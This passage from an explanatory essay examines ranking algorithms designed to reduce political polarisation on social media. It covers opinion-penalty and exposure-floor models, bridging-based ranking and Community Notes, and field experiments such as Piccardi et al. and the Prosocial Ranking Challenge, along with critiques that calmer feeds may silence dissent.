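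This supports Stray's preference for the thermometer, but a platform can't survey everyone after every post. It would have to rank by predicted effects, and the ranker would favour posts whose predictions happened to be too optimistic. Stray told Hendrix that affective polarisation in the United States had been rising by about half a point a year, so a model would have to detect the contribution of single posts to changes of that size. For now, the thermometer is much better suited to comparing two large groups of users with different feeds than to scoring posts.

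The experiments that switched engagement ranking off also weaken the case for a polarisation term, because if ordinary ranking has little effect on how people feel about the other party, the term has less harm to prevent. *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Stray, Ravi Iyer and Helena Puig Larrauri, argues, however, that conflict escalates over years, so short studies of average users can miss it.

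The essay also sets a goal that most of the measures leave out: constructive conflict, in which people fight over issues but still respect their opponents. In destructive conflict, they come to see their opponents as enemies. The essay calls suppressing all conflict "authoritarian pacification". A feed that separated the two sides of the bypass dispute, or brought everyone to the same opinion, could score well on several measures and still prevent the town from having a useful argument. The essay considers affective polarisation a reasonable place to start measuring.

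It also suggests that, in sensitive contexts, platforms stop ranking by comments, shares or time spent, as Facebook did with comments and shares for political posts. That would remove some of the reward for quarrels without adding a new measure for the ranker to game. But nothing would make the ranker favour a good argument over no argument.

Bridging-based ranking favours posts approved by people who usually disagree. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Bridging Systems* describes the aim of this ranking as making room for productive conflict. Tech Policy Press's *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It* objects that rewarding behaviour misses what mutual understanding means to the people involved.

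### Trading clicks against moderate opinions

Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization*, designed a recommender that minimises a combined cost:

$$\text{cost} = -\,\text{expected clicks} + \gamma \sum_i s(x_i)$$

The penalty $s(x_i)$ is zero if user $i$'s opinion lies within a moderate range, and otherwise grows with the square of the opinion's distance from that range. The weight $\gamma$ sets how many clicks the platform will give up for more moderate opinions. In simulations, the recommender significantly reduced polarisation and kept engagement high.

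Because the penalty applies to opinions, separating two extreme groups doesn't lower it unless their opinions become more moderate. Adding agreeable videos on other subjects doesn't lower it either. But the recommender can still reduce the penalty by steering people's opinions.

Suppose television and friends pull a user towards an opinion of 0.6, and the user's opinion settles halfway between that and the position of the articles the recommender shows. In one version of the paper's model, the chance of a click is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 xp$, where $x$ is the user's opinion and $p$ is the article's position. When $\gamma$ is zero, the recommender's best choice is to show articles at position 1, so the user's opinion settles at 0.8 and they click 90% of the time.

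With $\gamma$ at 1 and a moderate range that contains only 0, the recommender does best by showing only articles at −1, the opposite extreme. The user's opinion settles at −0.2, and they click 60% of the time. By this measure, the user is now more moderate, even though they have read only extreme articles from the other side. In practice, many people would stop reading or become angrier, and the recommender would have to learn that from their clicks.

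The recommender can't observe opinions, so it estimates them from clicks alone, and a change in clicking habits could look like a change of opinion. The penalty also favours the middle of the scale, so if a minority is right about a danger that most people ignore, the recommender will steer them away from that view.

### Requiring contact between groups

A platform can instead keep its usual objective and accept a rule about what everyone must see. In *Disincentivizing Polarization in Social Networks*, Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2023) began with a rule that no user's mix of posts may differ too much from the average mix, but it turned out to be unfair to minorities. Suppose 60% of the town likes only posts in favour of the bypass and 40% likes only posts against it. Suppose also that each category's share of a user's feed must be within 30 percentage points of its average share across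 all users. The platform then gets the most engagement by showing the majority only pro-bypass posts and filling half of the minority's feed with them.

Their preferred rule sets a floor for every user $i$ and category $j$:

$$\pi_i(j) \ge \gamma\,\bar\pi(j)$$

Here $\pi_i(j)$ is the chance that the platform shows user $i$ a post from category $j$, and $\bar\pi(j)$ is its average across all users. This $\gamma$ runs from 0, which allows full personalisation, to 1, which gives everyone the same mix. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, the best feed for the platform gives the majority 20% opposing posts and the minority 30%, so both sides share the burden of seeing them. Using data on real people's preferences, Borgs and colleagues found that more varied feeds made users only slightly worse off.

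The rule's floor adjusts to what the platform's users see, so a category that nobody wants can disappear. Celis and co-authors had earlier proposed fixed limits for each category, which would require a regulator to decide how much fashion or foreign news everyone should see. In one version of the rule, an auditor charges the platform for violations using only a record of the posts it showed, without access to its code.

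A floor of this kind rules out complete separation, but the platform can still avoid contested topics, because the floor falls with the average. If posts against the bypass shrink to 0.8% of what the town sees, they need to make up only 0.4% of what a supporter sees, or one post in 250. The rule also doesn't cover the quality of the posts, so a platform could meet it by showing the other side's dullest posts, or its most insulting ones, which might raise engagement.

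Fabbri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Rewiring What-to-Watch-Next Recommendations to Reduce Radicalization Pathways*, apply a similar idea to video sites. They give each harmful video a segregation score, which is the average number of steps it takes a viewer following recommendations at random to reach a neutral video. If 10% of viewers go straight from each harmful video to a neutral one, the score is 10. Their method lowers the highest score by replacing a limited number of recommendations while keeping every list nearly as relevant as before.

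The relevance requirement stops the platform from swapping in videos nobody would watch. But the count ends at the first neutral video, so a viewer who watches one cookery clip and goes straight back to extremist videos counts as having escaped. The score also depends on who labels videos as harmful.

Requiring contact between groups could backfire over time, because creators respond to their audiences. *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (2024) models users and creators who influence each other. In this model, the population is certain to polarise if the recommender always has some chance of showing any creator to any user. Showing each user only the top few creators can preserve more variety. The proof doesn't establish how long polarisation takes in practice, and the result depends on the model's rules for how people change. It is still a reason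 to keep checking the effects of a contact requirement after the first few months.

In the bypass example, the ranker would favour better conversation over separating the groups only if the platform kept contested viewing at 200 minutes and required a minimum amount of it to come from the other side. The ranker could then reduce hostile reactions only through its selection of opposing posts. It might select the most civil arguments, as Stray suggests, or posts so bland that nobody reacts to them. To find out which, the platform could give a thermometer survey to randomly chosen users with the old and new feeds. It would also need to follow up those who had stopped using the app and keep the answers out of the ranking formula.

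## Field experiments with feeds ranked to reduce hostility

Two teams have re-ranked real feeds to reduce hostility and then surveyed people about the other side. Neither team needed a platform's permission, because volunteers installed a browser extension that intercepted posts, sent the text to the researchers' server, and displayed the posts in the order the server returned. In both experiments, people's feelings about the two parties improved slightly. It is less clear whether the new feeds improved contact between the two sides or mostly kept their quarrels out of view.

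### Moving hostile posts up or down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, re-ranked the For You feeds of 1,256 American X users in summer 2024, during the presidential campaign. The 2024 version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, describes how a language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility. The signs were dislike of the other party; support for partisan violence, undemocratic practices or undemocratic candidates; opposition to cooperation between the parties; distrust of other people; reluctance to mix with opponents; and a biased view of political facts. A post with at least four of these counted as hostile. About a third of the political posts that participants normally saw, and 11%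 of all the posts they normally saw, were hostile by this measure.

After three days with their usual feeds, participants spent seven days in one of two experiments. In the first, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for a randomly chosen half, who saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In the second, with 529 people, it inserted an average of about 11 hostile posts a day from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure to such posts by 23%.

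The day after the experiment, people who had seen less hostility rated the other party 2.1 points warmer on the feeling thermometer than their control group, while those who had seen more rated it 2.5 points colder than theirs. Given the margins of error, each effect could be anywhere from about 0.2 points to more than 4. But the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Participants probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since 74% said they hadn't noticed any change in their experience of X.

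A 23% increase had about as large an effect as a 91% cut, which is odd because the cut should have had about four times the effect if each hostile post had the same effect. The margins of error are wide enough that the true effects may differ by that much. A hostile post may also stand out more when it comes from someone else's feed.

People who saw less hostility also reported less anger and sadness in short surveys within the feed, by about 5 and 4 points out of 100 respectively. These differences had disappeared by the final survey. The change in feelings about the other party lasted at least until the following day, but nobody measured it after that.

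In the 2024 version of their paper, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. Participants with less hostile feeds liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group. A platform would take a drop of about a sixth seriously, but the experiment was too small to distinguish it from chance. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which covered the published paper, people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes.

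### Approval from both sides

Besides demoting hostile posts, a platform can use bridging-based ranking, which promotes posts that people on both sides approve of. *Bridging Systems*, a paper by Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn for the Knight First Amendment Institute, illustrates how this differs from engagement ranking. Engagement ranking puts a post high in a user's feed if similar users liked it, regardless of what others thought. Bridging-based ranking puts the post that both sides like at the top and the most divisive one at the bottom.

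In the town divided over a bypass, suppose 60% of supporters and 4% of opponents would like a post mocking the opponents, while 25% of each side would like a post explaining the traffic figures. If the two sides are the same size, 32% of residents would like the mocking post and 25% would like the traffic post, so a ranker that counts likes puts the mocking post first. A bridging ranker could score each post by its approval on the side that likes it less, which would put the traffic post first, with 25% against 4% for the mocking post.

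The best-known use of this idea is Community Notes on X. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. The version that Wojcik and co-authors described in 2022, when the system was called Birdwatch, predicts the rating that person $u$ will give note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rating, $i_u$ is how generous the rater usually is, and $i_n$ is how helpful the note is. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the model estimates from the pattern of ratings. Suppose $\mu$ is 0.5 and there are two equally generous raters, one at +1 on the scale and one at −1. If the first gives a note 1 and the second gives it 0, the model can attribute the whole difference to viewpoint, with $f_n = 0.5$ and $i_n = 0$. If both give it 1, there is no difference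 for viewpoint to explain, so $i_n$ has to be 0.5. The system shows notes with a high $i_n$, so a note gains little from the approval of one side alone.

Community Notes only chooses which notes to attach to posts, which is a much smaller task than ranking a feed. It also relies on volunteers' ratings, and most posts never get careful ratings from both sides. Content that both sides approve of can still be hostile, since people on both sides of the bypass dispute might enjoy a nasty joke about the next town.

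### Five rankers on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, led by Jonathan Stray, tested five rankers, including one based on this idea. It ran from September 2024 to February 2025 on Facebook, Reddit and X, with 9,386 Americans who used these sites on a computer. Three of the rankers won a competition judged by academics. The organisers chose the other two, which use classifiers from Jigsaw, a unit of Google that partly funded them. Each ranker re-ordered the feeds of between 1,300 and 1,450 people, and about 2,700 kept their usual feeds as a control group.

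The two Jigsaw rankers only reorder posts and comments. "Uprank Bridging" scores the text of each one for reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity, and ranks by the average. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" also subtracts points for bad qualities:

$$S = B - \tfrac12 P - \tfrac12 T$$

$B$ is the same average of good qualities. $P$ averages the scores for fearmongering, stereotyping and a group of three related qualities (scapegoating, moral outrage and treating people as outsiders). $T$ averages the scores for toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on people's identity. Suppose a careful argument against the bypass has a $B$ of 0.6 and a birthday message has a $B$ of 0.3, both with no bad qualities, while an angry argument has a $B$ of 0.4, a $P$ of 0.6 and a $T$ of 0.2. Their totals are 0.6, 0.3 and 0. Uprank Bridging would rank the angry argument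 second, but the version with penalties ranks it last.

The competition winners bring in posts from outside the user's original feed. "Diverse Approval" replaces posts about political or social issues with ones that a language model predicts both the average Republican and the average Democrat would find valuable, interesting and engaging. "Challenging Stereotypes" replaces the most political fifth of the feed, mostly with posts that defy expectations, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democratic politician. "Add News" inserts stories from 95 reliable outlets, which make up to 15% of what the user sees, without removing any posts.

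Of the five rankers, only Diverse Approval strictly uses bridging-based ranking, and it relies on a language model's estimate of approval. The Jigsaw rankers score posts on how they are written, not on who likes them.

### What changed and what did not

Across all five rankers, an index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The index combines feeling thermometers with questions about how comfortable people are having friends from each party. The table shows each ranker's effect on polarisation and reported experiences, in standard deviations, and on active time, in minutes per day. An asterisk marks effects significant at the 5% level.

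| Ranker | Polarisation | Experiences | Facebook time | X time | Reddit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
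| All five, as published | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

The gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.5 points from an average of about 40, but this is significant only at the 10% level. The wider index is significant at the 5% level (p ≈ 0.02), but would not be after a strict correction for the ten preregistered primary outcomes. However, polarisation was the outcome the researchers most wanted to change, and all five estimates are in the same direction.

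About half of the fall in the index came from people warming to the other party, and the rest from people cooling towards their own. The result is therefore weaker than it looks next to Piccardi and colleagues' figure of 2.1 points, which covers only warmth towards the other party. If the thermometer gap split the same way as the index, the comparable figure is about 0.7 points.

Polarisation did not fall significantly among people who hadn't used X in the two weeks before the experiment, so changes to X may account for much of the effect. The experiment also produced no significant change in well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence, or beliefs about whether the other side supports violence. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

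People reported worse experiences on the platforms. The survey asked whether they had recently made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly, or seen something they considered bad for the world. Two rankers, Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, account for most of the decline. News is often grim, and both rankers show people posts from accounts they never chose to follow. Add News reduced polarisation but worsened people's experience, so whether it is better than the usual feed depends on which of the two matters more.

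The published totals for active time need some caution because they almost exactly match the paper's figures for the two Jigsaw rankers combined, and the paper doesn't explain why. A simple average of the five rankers gives a smaller fall on Facebook (0.29 minutes) and on Reddit (0.12), and a much smaller rise on X (0.13). The results for individual rankers are a safer guide, and they show that reducing hostility can either increase or reduce active time. The Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic ranker increased time on X by about 16% but reduced it on Facebook by about 7%, and Diverse Approval reduced time on X by about 17%.

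The researchers describe a six-month experiment, but by the final survey in mid-January the Jigsaw rankers had run for about four months and the others for about three, or less on Facebook. Stray and co-authors cite industry experience that users adjust to a new ranking within about three months, and conclude that the effects should last. Facebook's test of quality adjustments gives reason to doubt this, because its effect on activity after two years was in the opposite direction from its effect after one month.

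The experiment may also understate what a platform could achieve, since it did not change the feeds on people's phones. In the post *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Challenge team adds that less polarised users share less polarising material, and that journalists and politicians might change what they write if the ranking rewarded something else.

### Better contact or fewer arguments

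None of the six designs relies entirely on better contact between the two sides, or entirely on hiding what they disagree about.

Piccardi and colleagues' reduced-hostility feed demoted hostile posts, mostly taking them out of view, and added nothing from the other side. If other posts moved up in proportion, politics fell from 32% of the feed to about 25%. Chenyan Jia, a co-author, told Northeastern University "We didn't remove anything", and said the team had been cautious because of concerns about censorship. People could still reach the demoted posts by scrolling far enough, but a 91% drop in exposure is close to removal for most readers. The feed still included some politics, and the remaining political posts could still express disagreement.

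The Jigsaw rankers also keep every post. They move the average post by about 30% of the length of the list, or 15 places in a list of 50, which is a large change for someone who reads only the first ten. Their rankings don't depend on which side a post comes from or whether it is political, so a user might see more civil arguments from opponents or more non-political posts, such as birthday messages.

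Diverse Approval removes the most contested material, because it replaces every political or social post with one that both parties should like. Unlike a ranker that moves the feed away from politics, it keeps at least 15% of the feed on political or social issues. Challenging Stereotypes does more to introduce people to the other side. It alternates between liberal-leaning and conservative-leaning posts, some of which take a position the user disagrees with but come from a source the user agrees with. It also filters out strongly partisan posts, so users see only mild opponents.

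Add News comes closest to adding contact without removing anything. A quarter of its stories come from left-leaning outlets, a quarter from right-leaning ones and half from moderate ones. The ranker then matches stories to what each user has been reading, without checking that the mix stays balanced. Users also gain contact with news organisations rather than with people in the other party.

"Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" had the largest effects on polarisation, at 0.044 and 0.042. So adding material from a range of outlets and demoting hostile posts may both work. The experiment doesn't show that either works better than replacing political posts, because even the difference between "Add News" and "Diverse Approval" could be due to chance. But because the effect of "Diverse Approval" was small and uncertain, the case for bridging-based ranking of whole feeds still rests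 more on argument than on evidence.

### Scores that nobody was trying to game

The rankers in both experiments used fixed instructions and classifiers, which the researchers occasionally adjusted. They did not learn from the surveys used to evaluate them, so an improvement in the survey results is less likely to come from gaming the measure. If Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic had merely found posts that its classifiers overrated, its classifier score would have gone up, but there would be no reason to expect people's feelings about the parties to change.

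The Challenge also shows how easily such a score can measure the wrong thing. Jigsaw had built a classifier for nuance, meaning that a post considers several points of view, but the researchers dropped it after finding that it mostly responded to comment length. A platform that used the classifier in its value function without checking it would have promoted long comments and encouraged people to write them.

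Only a few thousand people saw the re-ranked feeds in the experiments, so nobody had a reason to write for the classifiers. If a large platform used the same score for years, publishers would learn to raise it. Some would make better arguments, but others would add a touching personal story to the same attack, much as YouTube's creators made their videos longer when the company began counting watch time. The Challenge team expects the new incentives to help, but the experiment didn't test this.

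A platform's ranker could also raise the Jigsaw score by separating the two sides. Polite posts from a user's own side score as well as polite posts from opponents, so if opponents' posts tend to sound angrier, the ranker would show fewer of them. Diverse Approval is harder to exploit this way because a post needs a good score from both parties. But that score comes from a language model that the researchers did not systematically validate for this task, and a publisher could look for posts the model overrates.

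People have begun using one of these scores outside an experiment. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reported that more than 60,000 people were using MySky, a feed on the social network Bluesky, by the end of August. MySky combines predicted engagement with a constructiveness score built on Jigsaw's classifiers, and each user decides how much weight to give each. MySky could eventually reveal how publishers respond to the score, but it won't by itself show whether the score reduces polarisation, because people who choose such a feed probably differ from those who don't.

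### Whether calmer feeds silence dissent

Writing in Tech Policy Press in 2022, Austin Clyde, then a visiting fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, objected to bridging-based ranking. Clyde worried that a ranker pushed hard enough towards bridging would soften public debate and silence some views, asked whether climate campaigners should have to tone down alarming news to be heard, and argued that extreme positions sometimes move a society forward.

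Supporters of bridging sometimes point to citizens' assemblies, where a varied group spends days discussing an issue with a moderator and often ends up less polarised. Clyde replied that the people in an assembly leave with opinions they have thought through and can endorse. Someone scrolling a feed has no part in the calculation that determines which views are worth seeing, and may never find out how it was made.

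In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray and co-authors say they aim for constructive conflict rather than agreement. For example, a campaigner can oppose a new bypass as fiercely as ever, as long as they don't treat its supporters as enemies.

How well the reply works depends on the ranker. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic can still rank a furious post high if it is well argued. A post gains about 0.17 points for the top reasoning score of 1 and loses only about 0.06 for the top moral outrage score. But the classifiers for outrage, scapegoating and treating people as outsiders tend to score the same posts highly. If all three give the top score, the post loses 0.17, which cancels the gain from its reasoning.

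Clyde's objection is stronger against the rankers that replace posts. Challenging Stereotypes screens out very pessimistic posts as well as strongly partisan ones, so it could reject an accurate climate warning for being bleak. Diverse Approval admits only posts that the average partisan on each side is likely to value, so posts campaigning against something both parties accept would have difficulty qualifying, however good their case. Add News removes no posts, so dissenters lose only the feed positions that the added news stories take.

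The researchers used affective polarisation, empathy with the other party and support for political violence to measure constructive conflict, but these only partly capture that goal. Only affective polarisation improved, and half of that improvement came from people feeling less warmly towards their own party. People who had grown tired of politics might give the same answers. The researchers also asked a weekly question in the feed and detected no change in interest in the campaign, which counts against that explanation, but they received only about 1,600 answers.

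None of the survey outcomes measured whether people argued more productively, changed their minds for good reasons or stopped speaking up, or whether unpopular causes lost readers. In an April 2026 lecture on *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Ceren Budak, one of the researchers, discussed how hard it had been to construct outcomes and how much the project relied on toxicity scores. Such scores can identify insults but don't measure whether an argument did any good.

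The extension also saved 1.2 million posts and comments that participants wrote. The researchers plan to report in a companion study how toxic these were. To test for constructive conflict, they would also need to check whether people kept replying to opponents, whether they gave reasons, and whether people with minority views still took part.
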